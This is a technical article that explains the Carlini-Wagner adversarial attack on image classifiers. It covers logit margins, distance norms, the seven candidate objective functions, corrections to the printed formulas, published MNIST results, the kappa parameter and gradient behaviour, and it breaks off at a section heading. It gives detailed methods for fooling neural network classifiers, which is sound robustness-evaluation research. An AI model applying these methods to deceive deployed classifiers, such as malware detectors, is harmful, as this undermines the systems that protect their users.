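# The Carlini-Wagner attack: finding small adversarial perturbations with a logit margin

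## Adversarial examples and the search for the smallest one

The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change to an input that makes a neural network classifier choose a wrong class. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner described it in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016, published 2017). They built it to test defensive distillation, a defence that at the time seemed to stop nearly every known attack. It is still used to measure robustness, because the size of the change it needs is an estimate of how much disturbance a network can withstand. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a set of guidelines for testing defences, recommends it as a starting point for attacks that measure change by Euclidean distance.

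### Logits and probabilities

A classifier takes an input *x*, such as an image, and returns one label out of a fixed set. To the network an image is a list of *n* pixel values, here scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The network computes one raw score for each class. These scores are the logits, and $Z(x)_i$ denotes the logit of class *i*. A last step, the softmax function, turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

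$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

By convention, $F(x)_i$ is the probability that *x* belongs to class *i*. The label $C(x)$ is the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit.

Suppose a network with three classes gives a photograph the logits 4 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and −1 for "truck". The exponentials are 54.6, 7.39 and 0.37, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 87.6%, 11.8% and 0.6%, so the label is "cat". The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all three logits would not change them.

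If an attacker wants the label "dog", then "dog" is the target class, written *t*. The logit margin is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit. The highest of the other logits here is cat's, so the margin is 4 − 2 = 2. The label changes to "dog" once the margin drops below zero. Logits of 2.9 for "cat", 3.1 for "dog" and −1 for the third class are enough, although they give "dog" a probability of only 54%.

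### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that lies very close to an ordinary one but that the classifier gets wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They had expected a network that recognises objects well to ignore changes too small to alter what a picture shows. On MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, they found changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 per pixel that reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable to a person, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial directions are therefore rare, so an attacker has to search for them.

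A targeted attack must make the classifier $C$ assign the altered input $x'$ to a chosen wrong class $t$, so that $C(x') = t$. An untargeted attack may produce any wrong class, so it is easier. Which kind matters depends on the application. For example, a malware writer wants a detector to label a malicious program benign, and has no use for the opposite mistake.

Most of the attacks below also assume white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the network's architecture and all its parameters and can compute how any output changes with any pixel. Carlini and colleagues defend this assumption with Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which states that a designer should never count on the method being secret. A network that withstands white-box attacks also withstands attackers who know less, but the reverse does not hold. An attacker who can only send queries can also train a substitute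 network, attack it, and use the resulting adversarial examples on the original.

"Close" needs a distance. The literature on images mostly uses three, all of them norms of the perturbation $\delta = x' - x$:

- $L_0$ counts the pixels that differ.
- $L_2$ is the Euclidean length, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$.
- $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel.

Turning one pixel of an MNIST digit from black to white is a change of size 1 in $L_0$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.1 is a change of size 784 in $L_0$, 2.8 in $L_2$ and 0.1 in $L_\infty$. The second change is larger than the first in $L_0$ and $L_2$ but ten times smaller in $L_\infty$, so a robustness figure means little unless the distance is stated. None of the three distances matches human perception exactly, and Carlini and Wagner decline to say which is closest. They built one attack for each. The $L_2$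 attack is the basic one, and the $L_0$ attack calls it repeatedly as a subroutine.

### Smallest change or fixed budget

The search for the closest adversarial example is a constrained minimisation. For a given input *x* and target *t*, find the perturbation that solves

$$\text{minimise } \mathcal{D}(x, x+\delta) \quad \text{such that} \quad C(x+\delta) = t, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the chosen distance. The first constraint demands the wrong label, and the second keeps every pixel in its valid range so that the result is still an image. An attack on this problem is a minimum-perturbation attack, and the Carlini-Wagner attack is one. Its output for each input is a distance, which evaluators usually average over a test set.

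A fixed-budget attack starts from the other end. The evaluator sets a limit, epsilon, and the attacker may use any perturbation within it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write this as a maximisation,

$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

in which $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed perturbations, $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, *y* is the correct label and *L* is a loss that grows as the network does worse. The usual loss is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Using less than the whole budget earns nothing. The output for each input is a success or a failure, and the summary over a test set is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the network still classifies correctly. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) has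 a model claim of this kind: 90% accuracy against $L_\infty$ changes of at most 0.031, with full white-box access for the attacker.

Solving the minimum-perturbation problem gives more information than running an attack with a fixed budget. If one knew the smallest untargeted distance for every test input, the robust accuracy at any epsilon would be the share of inputs whose distance exceeds epsilon. A fixed-budget attack measures robustness at only one epsilon, but its search is simpler because the attacker does not have to trade distance against misclassification.

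### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Neither problem has a practical exact solution for networks of useful size, so attacks find approximate solutions by following gradients. If an attack finds an adversarial example at distance 0.5, the smallest distance is at most 0.5, but a closer example may exist. If an attack finds nothing, an adversarial example may still exist. The distance that an attack reports is therefore an upper bound on the true minimum, and robust accuracy under attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

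Weak attacks make defences look more robust than they are. Suppose a defence leaves the true minimum distance at 1 but interferes with an attack so that it finds no adversarial example closer than 3. The measured robustness triples although the true robustness has not changed, and the apparent gain will disappear under a stronger attack.

The distance an attack finds is only an upper bound on the smallest adversarial distance, and checking how loose that bound is requires the exact minimum. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) finds the minimum to any desired precision through repeated calls to Reluplex, a program that either proves that no adversarial example exists within a given distance or returns one. The underlying problem is NP-complete, so the paper uses an MNIST network with three layers and fewer than 100 hidden neurons. It tests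 the Carlini-Wagner attack, adapted to $L_\infty$, on ten images with nine target classes each. Reluplex finished on 38 of these 90 cases, for which the attack's average distance was 0.042 and the true average minimum was 0.038.

That is a fairly tight bound on average, but in many instances the true minimum was 30% or 40% below the best that the iterative attack had found. Gradient descent had settled in a local minimum, and starting again from random points nearby did not help much. The attack was about equally loose on a second network, hardened by adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples. On the 35 cases that Reluplex finished for both networks, the true average rose from 0.039 to 0.165 and the attack's from 0.042 to 0.18. The attack alone would therefore have given a nearly correct estimate of how much the defence helped. Comparing defences requires an attack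 that errs by a similar amount on each, and one cannot assume this when a defence interferes with gradients.

### Attacks before 2017

The first method came with the discovery itself. Szegedy and colleagues could not solve the constrained problem directly, since the condition on the label is a jump from false to true with no slope to follow. They replaced it with a penalty, the cross-entropy loss for the target class, and minimised

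$$c\,\|\delta\| + \text{loss}(x+\delta, t) \quad \text{such that} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

The optimiser was box-constrained L-BFGS, which uses recent gradients to estimate curvature and keeps each variable within set limits. The constant *c* weighs closeness against the loss, and a line search over *c* looks for the value that gives the closest successful example. This procedure would be exact for a convex loss, but neural networks are not convex, so the result is an approximation. It still produced a visually near-identical adversarial example for every sample tested.

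Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave up closeness for speed. Their fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the loss once and moves every pixel by epsilon in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

A targeted version subtracts the gradient of the target's loss instead. The method relies on networks behaving almost linearly over short distances. In a linear model with *n* inputs and weights of average magnitude *m*, changing each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$. With 784 pixels, weights averaging 0.1 and an epsilon of 0.1, the shift is 7.84, enough to overturn a logit margin of 2, although no pixel has moved by more than a tenth of its range. With an epsilon of 0.25, the method drove a simple softmax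 classifier on MNIST to an error rate of 99.9%. Its inventors designed it to demonstrate this linearity, not to find the nearest adversarial example, and Carlini and colleagues warn against using it as the only test of a defence.

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) refined the fast gradient sign method by applying it repeatedly with a small step size, clipping the image after each step so that no pixel differed by more than epsilon from its original value. They changed pixels by 1 on the 0–255 scale at each step and, for an epsilon of 16, took 20 steps. On 50,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, this basic iterative method fooled the classifier more often than a single step for every epsilon below 48.

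Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the form in which the method became standard. Mądry and colleagues published it a year after the basic iterative method:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^k + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^k, y))\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ returns the point to the allowed region if a step leaves it. The only real difference from the basic iterative method is that PGD starts from a random point in the region, and often restarts several times. In experiments with 100,000 restarts per image, the final losses were close together, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. The local minima in the Reluplex experiment are some evidence against a strong reading of that conjecture, at least for minimum distances.

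### Defensive distillation

In 2015 no defence against adversarial examples both worked well and took little compute. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) proposed a defence that needed no change of architecture and no adversarial examples for training. It adapted distillation, a technique for compressing a large network by training a smaller one on its outputs. In the adapted version, both networks are the same size, and the softmax has a temperature *T* that divides every logit before the exponentials. High temperatures flatten the probabilities, so at *T* = 10 the probabilities for cat, dog and truck in the earlier example become 41%, 34% and 25%.

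The recipe has four steps:

1. Train a first network, the teacher, on the ordinary labels with the softmax at a high temperature *T*.
2. Run the teacher on every training image at the same temperature and keep its probabilities as soft labels.
3. Train a second network of identical shape on the soft labels, again at temperature *T*.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 when the second network goes into use.

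Papernot and colleagues hoped that soft labels, which record for instance that a badly written 7 looks a little like a 1, would keep the network from fitting its training data too tightly and so make it less sensitive to small changes. They tested this with JSMA, a targeted attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount, and let it change at most 112 input values. On 100 MNIST images with nine targets each, its success rate fell from 95.89% on the ordinary network to 0.45%, or about four of 900 attempts, on one distilled at *T* = 100. Later papers quote this drop as "from 95% to 0.5%". On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the rate fell from 87.89% to 5.11%. Accuracy on clean images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. In *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (July 2016), Papernot and McDaniel reported a similar result for the fast gradient sign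 method, whose success rate on MNIST fell from 88% to under 1.5%.

All these figures are upper bounds on robustness, obtained with attacks not claimed to be optimal, and they were superseded within the month. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, suspected that distillation stopped the attack only by inflating the logits, which disrupted its calculations. They divided the logits by *T* again before the softmax, made two other minor changes to JSMA, and reached the target class on 96.4% of images while altering 4.7% of the pixels on average. Against an undistilled network, the modified attack succeeded on 86% of images and had to change more pixels. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), by the inventors of defensive distillation, accepted that attackers could now evade the defence.

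That repair was specific to one defence and gave designers little guidance on how to test a new one. For their longer paper, Carlini and Wagner returned to the penalty formulation of Szegedy and colleagues and tried replacing cross-entropy with different functions.

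## Choosing the objective: seven candidates and the logit margin

The condition that the label must be *t* gives gradient descent no slope to follow. Carlini and Wagner replaced the condition with a function *f* of the image, which they required to satisfy

$$C(x+\delta) = t \quad \text{if and only if} \quad f(x+\delta) \le 0$$

A suitable *f* is positive while the network still gives some other label and falls gradually as the image approaches the target class. The problem becomes: minimise $\mathcal{D}(x, x+\delta)$ such that $f(x+\delta) \le 0$ and every pixel stays in its range. Carlini and Wagner then moved *f* out of the constraints and into the quantity to be minimised:

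$$\text{minimise } \mathcal{D}(x, x+\delta) + c \cdot f(x+\delta) \quad \text{such that} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

The positive constant *c* sets the trade-off between lowering *f* and keeping the distance small. At *c* = 4, lowering *f* by 1 offsets an increase of 4 in the distance. The penalty method of Szegedy and colleagues has the same structure, but its constant multiplies the distance, so a large constant in one formula corresponds to a small one in the other.

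### The seven candidates

Many functions could serve as *f*, and Carlini and Wagner chose among seven by experiment. In the formulas below, $(u)^+$ is the larger of *u* and 0. Softplus, $\log(1+e^u)$, is a smooth version of $(u)^+$, near 0 when *u* is very negative and near *u* when *u* is large. It equals log 2 at *u* = 0, so two of the formulas subtract log 2. The formulas follow the printed ones, with *x'* for the altered image and *m* for a difference that recurs in four of them.

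Two candidates are built on cross-entropy:

- $f_1(x') = -\text{loss}_{F,t}(x') + 1$, where $\text{loss}_{F,t}$ is the cross-entropy loss for the target class
- $f_5(x') = -\log(2F(x')_t - 2)$

Three use the probabilities directly. In two of them, $m_F = \max_{i \ne t} F(x')_i - F(x')_t$ is the highest other probability minus the target's:

- $f_2(x') = (m_F)^+$, the difference cut off at zero
- $f_3(x') = \text{softplus}(m_F) - \log 2$, the same difference, smoothed
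- $f_4(x') = (0.5 - F(x')_t)^+$, the amount by which the target's probability falls short of one half

The last two are $f_2$ and $f_3$ with logits in place of probabilities, so that $m_F$ gives way to the logit margin, $m_Z = \max_{i \ne t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t$:

- $f_6(x') = (m_Z)^+$, the logit margin cut off at zero
- $f_7(x') = \text{softplus}(m_Z) - \log 2$, the logit margin smoothed

The best-performing objective, $f_6$, follows almost directly from the definition of the label. The network outputs *t* once the logit margin is no longer positive, and $f_6$ is that margin with negative values set to zero.

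For the photograph with logits of 4 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and −1 for "truck", and with "dog" as the target, $f_6 = \max(4 - 2, 0) = 2$. After a perturbation that moves the logits to 2.9, 3.1 and −1, the margin is −0.2, so $f_6$ is 0. The other candidates take these values on the same two images:

| Candidate, as printed | Before (label "cat") | After (label "dog") |
|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | −1.13 | 0.39 |
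| $f_2$ | 0.76 | 0 |
| $f_3$ | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| $f_4$ | 0.38 | 0 |
| $f_5$ | undefined | undefined |
| $f_6$ | 2 | 0 |
| $f_7$ | 1.43 | −0.10 |

A valid *f* should be positive in the first column and zero or negative in the second. The printed $f_1$ has its signs reversed, and the printed $f_5$ is undefined.

### Errors in the printed formulas

The function $f_1$ has the wrong sign. Cross-entropy for the target is large when the target is improbable, so $f_1(x') = 1 - \text{loss}_{F,t}(x')$ is negative when the target's probability is below 1/e, about 37%. Minimising it would push the image away from the target class. The natural correction is $\text{loss}_{F,t}(x') - 1$.

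The logarithm in $f_5$ is undefined because the probability $F(x')_t$ never exceeds 1, so $2F(x')_t - 2$ is never positive. The function $-\log(2F(x')_t)$ would make sense, since it is zero when the target's probability is one half and negative above that.

Both errors look like leftovers from an untargeted attack. In an earlier version of the paper, Carlini and Wagner write that they modified their best objective so that "we can perform targeted misclassification", which implies that the first candidates aimed only to escape the correct class, *s*. For an untargeted attack, $-\text{loss}_{F,s} + 1$ has the right sign, and $-\log(2 - 2F_s)$ is well defined and reaches zero when the probability of the correct class falls to one half. Replacing *s* with *t* and reversing the subtraction produces the printed $f_5$. The note under the formulas still defines *s*, although none of the seven uses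 it.

*My benchmark for large language models* (Carlini, 2024) contains nearly 100 questions for testing AI systems that generate text. One question reproduces the seven formulas and asks which are wrong, and the answer key lists $f_1$, $f_3$, $f_4$, $f_5$ and $f_7$. The algebra does not support including $f_3$ and $f_7$, because softplus of *u* is at most log 2 exactly when *u* is at most zero. Both therefore meet the condition, as $f_2$ and $f_6$ do.

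$f_4$ can be positive even when the network predicts the target class. With ten classes, a target at 30% has the highest probability if the other nine have about 8% each, yet $f_4$ is still 0.2. The prediction depends on how the remaining probability is split. A target at 40% has the highest probability if two other classes have 30% each, but not if a single other class has 60%. So with three or more classes, no function of the target's probability alone can be at most zero exactly when the network predicts the target. That rules out $f_1$, $f_4$ and $f_5$, even after correction.

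The constants hardly matter in practice, because adding a number to *f* leaves its gradient unchanged. They matter only if a program uses the sign of *f* to decide whether the attack has succeeded, and checking the predicted label is safer.

### The comparison on MNIST

Carlini and Wagner combined each of the seven functions with three ways of keeping pixels between 0 and 1, which makes 21 versions of the attack:

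- Change of variables writes each pixel as $\frac{1}{2}(\tanh(w) + 1)$, which always lies in the valid range, and searches over *w*.
- Clipped gradient descent lets its variables leave the range and clips only the image that goes into the network.
- Projected gradient descent takes an ordinary step and then moves any pixel that has left the range back to its edge.

Carlini and Wagner ran every version on 1,000 random instances. For each instance, they took 20 steps of binary search over *c*, and at each value of *c* they ran 10,000 iterations of Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each variable. That is 200,000 iterations per image, target and version. The attack usually needs fewer, since Adam came within 5% of its optimum in 1,000 iterations 92% of the time.

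The difficulty of a targeted attack depends on the target. For example, a 4 is closer to a 9 than to a 0. Carlini and Wagner therefore reported results for a random wrong class (the average case), the easiest wrong class (the best case) and the hardest wrong class (the worst case). Each cell in the results table from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, reproduced here in part, gives the mean $L_2$ distance and the attack's success rate.

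| Objective | Best case, change of variables | Average case, change of variables | Worst case, change of variables | Average case, clipped | Average case, projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 2.46, 100% | 4.35, 100% | 7.76, 100% | 5.21, 100% | 4.11, 100% |
| $f_2$ | 4.55, 80% | 3.22, 44% | 2.93, 18% | 8.99, 63% | 15.06, 74% |
| $f_3$ | 4.54, 77% | 3.47, 44% | 3.09, 17% | 9.55, 63% | 15.84, 74% |
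| $f_4$ | 5.01, 86% | 4.03, 55% | 3.55, 24% | 7.49, 71% | 7.60, 71% |
| $f_5$ | 1.97, 100% | 3.58, 100% | 6.42, 100% | 4.20, 100% | 3.47, 100% |
| $f_6$ | 1.94, 100% | 3.47, 100% | 6.03, 100% | 4.11, 100% | 3.41, 100% |
| $f_7$ | 1.96, 100% | 3.53, 100% | 6.20, 100% | 4.14, 100% | 3.43, 100% |

In the average case with the change of variables, $f_6$ needed a mean distance of 3.47 and the cross-entropy objective $f_1$ needed 4.35, about 25% more. Both succeeded on every instance. The probability-based functions $f_2$, $f_3$ and $f_4$ succeeded on only 44% to 55% of instances.

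The mean distances for these three functions cover successful attacks only, so they are easy to misread. In the average case, $f_2$ has a lower mean than $f_6$ (3.22 against 3.47), but this leaves out the 56% of instances on which $f_2$ failed. Its mean falls from 4.55 for the easiest targets to 2.93 for the hardest because only the least difficult instances remain in the average. With projected gradient descent, $f_2$ succeeded more often, on 74% of instances, but at a mean distance of 15.06, which is hardly a small change when the largest possible distance between two MNIST images is 28.

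Carlini and Wagner nevertheless call cross-entropy ($f_1$) "the worst performing objective function". In their own table it never failed, while $f_2$ to $f_4$ often did, so it is the worst only among the four functions that always succeeded. They also report a factor of three in quality between the best and the worst objective, which is far more than the gap between $f_6$ and cross-entropy in any column. The 25% figure is the appropriate one to cite for the weakness of cross-entropy.

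Even the 25% is uncertain. If both cross-entropy formulas are corrected in the obvious way, $f_1$ becomes the loss minus 1 and $f_5$ becomes the loss minus log 2. These differ only by a constant, so gradient descent should follow the same path with either, yet the table gives 4.35 for $f_1$ and 3.58 for $f_5$. At least one of the functions in the experiment must have differed from its corrected formula. A cut-off at zero in one of them could explain the gap, but the paper does not mention one. If the $f_5$ row represents plain cross-entropy, the advantage of $f_6$ on this network shrinks to about 3%.

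The result for $f_5$ is close to that for $f_7$, and algebra suggests why. Cross-entropy can be written in terms of logits as

$$\text{loss}_{F,t}(x') = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \ne t} e^{Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t}\Big)$$

Keeping only the largest term of the sum leaves the softplus of the logit margin, which is $f_7$ plus log 2. With two classes, the function with the full sum and $f_7$ differ only by that constant. With more classes, the difference stays close to log 2 as long as one rival dominates. On the unaltered photograph, the corrected $f_5$ is 1.44 and $f_7$ is 1.43.

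The differences among $f_5$, $f_6$ and $f_7$ are too small to support a ranking. The table omits the standard deviations mentioned in its caption, but an earlier version of the paper gives a standard deviation of 1.30 for its $L_2$ attack on MNIST. With a similar spread here, the standard error of a mean over 1,000 instances would be about 0.04, and the gap between $f_6$ and $f_7$ is only 0.06. Still, $f_6$ had the lowest mean among the always-successful functions in eight of the nine combinations of case and pixel method, and in the ninth its mean was 0.01 above the lowest. The method of keeping pixels valid made a larger difference. For $f_6$, clipping raised the average-case distance from 3.47 to 4.11.

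Carlini and Wagner found the same ordering of objectives on CIFAR-10. However, both networks were undefended, and the ranking may not hold for networks trained to resist attack. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) tested such networks, with weights limited so that the output can change only slowly as the input changes, and its results support the logit margin. On one MNIST network of this kind, trained with a margin of 0.3, the fast gradient sign method needed $f_6$ to generate adversarial examples. On the other networks in the experiment, $f_6$ gave stronger ones. This attack takes a single step with a fixed budget, so the results are evidence about the objective but not about the full Carlini-Wagner search. PGD also had difficulty with the network trained with a margin of 0.3, and worked only with 200 iterations and a random start one tenth of the usual size.

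*Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2020) compared the objectives of L-BFGS, the iterative fast gradient sign method and the Carlini-Wagner attack on ImageNet, and found that cross-entropy optimises faster but in a more constrained space. The 2017 protocol could not reveal this speed advantage because it gave every run 10,000 iterations. Speed matters much more when an evaluator can run only a few dozen.

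### What the cut-off does

$f_6$ differs from $f_7$ in having a cut-off at zero. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, explains that the cut-off helps because once the network outputs the target class, *f* is zero and the search minimises only the distance.

A one-dimensional example makes this precise. Suppose that the logit margin starts at 2 and falls by 1 for every unit of distance *d* from the original image. The closest adversarial example is then at *d* = 2. Using the squared distance, as the $L_2$ attack does, the quantity to minimise is

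$$d^2 + c \cdot (2 - d)^+$$

Before the border, moving outwards raises the first term at a rate of 2*d* and lowers the second at a rate of *c*. With *c* = 3 the two rates balance at *d* = 1.5, where the margin is still 0.5, so the attack fails. With *c* = 4 they balance at the border, *d* = 2. For any larger *c* the minimum stays there, because beyond the border the second term is already zero and moving further only adds distance. The claim that some *c* makes the two problems equivalent therefore holds in this example, and any *c* of at least 4 works.

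With $f_7$ in place of $f_6$, the minimum lies at the border only when *c* is exactly 8. Softplus keeps falling after the label has changed, so a larger constant moves the minimum past the border, to about 2.7 at *c* = 16. A fine search over *c* can compensate, which may be why $f_7$ did almost as well with 20 search steps. On a real network, too large a constant also harms $f_6$, because gradient descent then takes greedy early steps towards the target class.

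### The final form and kappa

The version of *f* that Carlini and Wagner built into their $L_2$ attack lets the attacker choose how far the target must lead:

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

When kappa is 0, this is $f_6$. When kappa is positive, *f* keeps falling after the label has changed and stops only when the target's logit exceeds the highest other logit by kappa. In the altered photograph, where "dog" leads "cat" by 0.2, a kappa of 1 would give *f* = −0.2, and the search would continue until the lead reached 1. The condition on *f* still holds, since *f* is zero or negative exactly when the target's logit is at least as large as every other logit. Some programs use $(\max_{i \ne t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t + \kappa)^+$ instead, which equals *f* plus kappa and so has the same gradient.

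A lead of kappa logits makes the target's probability $e^\kappa$ times the leading rival's, or about 2.7 times at kappa = 1 and 148 times at kappa = 5. Since kappa is measured in logits, a given value is a weaker requirement on a network with large logits, such as a defensively distilled one.

Carlini and Wagner set kappa to 0 for their minimum-distance attacks, which leaves the adversarial example at the border between two classes. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that a further slight change may then reverse the misclassification. At an exact tie, $f_6$ is already zero although the label could be either class, and a small kappa such as 0.01 avoids such ties. Larger values produce adversarial examples that are farther from the original input but misclassified with more confidence, which helps them fool other networks too.

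### Kinship with the hinge loss

The same formula was already in use for training classifiers. Crammer and Singer (2001), in *On the Algorithmic Implementation of Multiclass Kernel-based Vector Machines*, extended the notion of a margin from two classes to many. Their subject was the support vector machine, a classifier trained to separate classes by as wide a gap as possible, and their definition allowed one to train it on all classes directly instead of splitting the task into many two-class problems. The resulting multiclass hinge loss, for scores $s_i$ and correct class *y*, is

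$$\max\Big(0,\; 1 + \max_{i \ne y} s_i - s_y\Big)$$

The multiclass hinge loss is zero once the score of the correct class *y* exceeds every other class's score by at least 1. If the target class *t* replaces *y* and the scores are logits, this loss is the Carlini-Wagner objective with kappa = 1, apart from a constant. The attack is therefore like training the classifier on a false label, except that the weights stay fixed and the pixels change.

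The other candidates also resemble losses based on the logit margin. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) uses the plain margin, without a cut-off, as a surrogate loss, a smoother stand-in for counting errors. It also derives the hinge and logistic losses for two-class problems by applying different functions to the margin. The logistic loss is the softplus of the rival's lead, which is $f_7$ without its constant. Evaluators who use the margin as a loss subtract the correct class's logit from the largest other logit and maximise the result, so a positive value means that the network is wrong. In the targeted objective, a positive value means that the attack has not yet succeeded.

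When a linear support vector machine is trained with the hinge loss, every local minimum is also a global one, because the loss is convex in the scores and the scores are linear in the weights. A deep network's logits are not linear in the pixels, so minimising the same formula over an image can end in a local minimum that is not global.

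## Where the gradient vanishes and where it does not

In an untargeted attack on a confident network, the gradient of cross-entropy vanishes, which is a common explanation for the logit margin's advantage. But Carlini and Wagner designed the margin for targeted attacks, where cross-entropy keeps its gradient until the network predicts the target class.

How small the gradient gets also matters. If it rounds to exactly zero, any attack that follows it stops. If it is tiny but not zero, an attack that uses only its sign, or that rescales every step to a fixed size, is almost unaffected. A search that weighs the objective against distance with a fixed constant *c* works less well, because a *c* large enough to move the image at the start may be far too large later on.

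### Four gradients

All the objectives compared here depend on the image only through the logits. By the chain rule, each objective's gradient is therefore a weighted sum of the logit gradients $\nabla Z_i$, which list how fast the logit of class *i* changes with each pixel. At a given image, the choice of objective affects only the weights. In the formulas below, *y* is the correct class, *t* the target class and *r* the leading rival.

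The logit margin is a difference of two logits, so its gradient is a difference of two logit gradients:

$$\nabla (Z_r - Z_t) = \nabla Z_r - \nabla Z_t$$

The margin's gradient gives the rival's logit a weight of 1 and the target's a weight of −1, whatever the size of the logits. A step against this gradient lowers the rival's logit and raises the target's. If another class becomes the leading rival, the weight of 1 moves to that class's logit. Once the target leads by kappa, the cut-off sets the gradient to zero, as intended.

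The other three objectives contain softmax probabilities. The logarithm of a probability is $\log F_i = Z_i - \log \sum_j e^{Z_j}$, and differentiating it gives

$$\nabla \log F_i = \nabla Z_i - \sum_j F_j \nabla Z_j = \sum_{j \ne i} F_j\,(\nabla Z_i - \nabla Z_j)$$

The last step uses the fact that the probabilities sum to one. Targeted cross-entropy is $-\log F_t$, so its gradient is

$$\nabla\, \text{loss}_{F,t} = \sum_{i \ne t} F_i\,(\nabla Z_i - \nabla Z_t)$$

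This is a weighted sum of differences like the one in the margin's gradient, with one difference for each class other than the target, and the weights add up to $1 - F_t$. When a targeted attack begins, $F_t$ is close to zero, so the weights add up to almost 1. If the network is confident in the correct class, nearly all the weight falls on that class, which also has the largest logit, so the gradient is almost identical to the margin's. The gradient shrinks toward zero only as $F_t$ approaches 1.

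An attacker who works with the target's probability directly minimises $-F_t$. Since $\nabla F_t = F_t \nabla \log F_t$, the gradient is

$$\nabla(-F_t) = F_t \sum_{i \ne t} F_i\,(\nabla Z_i - \nabla Z_t)$$

Let $F_t$ be the softmax probability of the target class. The gradient of the loss $-F_t$ has the same direction as the gradient of targeted cross-entropy, $-\log F_t$, but is only $F_t$ times as large, and $F_t$ is tiny at the start of an attack on a confident network. Cross-entropy avoids this shrinkage because differentiating the logarithm gives a factor of $1/F_t$, which cancels $F_t$.

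An untargeted attack raises the cross-entropy of the correct class, which amounts to minimising $\log F_y$:

$$\nabla \log F_y = \sum_{i \ne y} F_i\,(\nabla Z_y - \nabla Z_i)$$

The weights now add up to $1 - F_y$, which is close to zero whenever the network gives the correct class a probability near one. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the same formula, with the factor $-1 + p_y$ in front of the correct class's logit gradient. For both targeted and untargeted cross-entropy, the gradient is proportional to one minus the probability of the class used in the loss. That class already has a high probability in an untargeted attack, but a low one in a targeted attack.

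### The weights in numbers

An example photograph has logits of 10 for "cat" (the correct class), 4 for "dog" (the target) and 1 for "truck". The probabilities are 99.74%, 0.25% and 0.01%. The table gives the weights on the logit gradients of cat, dog and truck, computed in 32-bit arithmetic, first for these logits and then for the same logits multiplied by 100. Each objective is written to be minimised, so a positive weight means the attack lowers that class's logit.

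| Objective | Weights at (10, 4, 1) | Weights at (1000, 400, 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | 1, −1, 0 | 1, −1, 0 |
| Targeted cross-entropy | 0.9974, −0.9975, 0.0001 | 1, −1, 0 |
| Minus the target's probability | 0.0025, −0.0025, 0.0000003 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Untargeted cross-entropy, sign reversed | 0.0026, −0.0025, −0.0001 | 0, 0, 0 |

At the original scale, the gradients of the margin and targeted cross-entropy agree to within 0.3%, while the other two gradients are about 400 times smaller. The smaller gradients are still usable because a sign-based attack would take the same full-size step with any of these gradients, except at pixels where the small truck term determines the sign.

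Multiplying the logits by 100 does not change the label of any image, but it reduces the exact probability of "dog" to $e^{-600}$, or about $10^{-261}$. The smallest positive 32-bit number is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores zero. This underflow does not affect the margin, and targeted cross-entropy now has exactly the same gradient as the margin. The gradients of the other two objectives are zero. 64-bit numbers could represent the probability of "dog", but not that of "truck", which is about $10^{-391}$.

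Targeted cross-entropy keeps a usable gradient only if the program computes it from the logits. If the program computes the probabilities first, the target's probability can be rounded to zero. Taking its logarithm then makes the gradient infinity times zero, which is undefined. Some programs avoid this by replacing very small probabilities with a fixed minimum, but the gradient is then zero because the minimum is a constant.

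Once the attack succeeds, the gradient of targeted cross-entropy nearly vanishes. At logits of 4, 10 and 1, the target "dog" has 99.74% of the probability, and the weights on the logits are 0.0025, −0.0026 and 0.0001. A margin objective with kappa = 20 still has weights of 1 on the runner-up and −1 on "dog", because the lead of 6 is less than kappa.

### Rounding before zero

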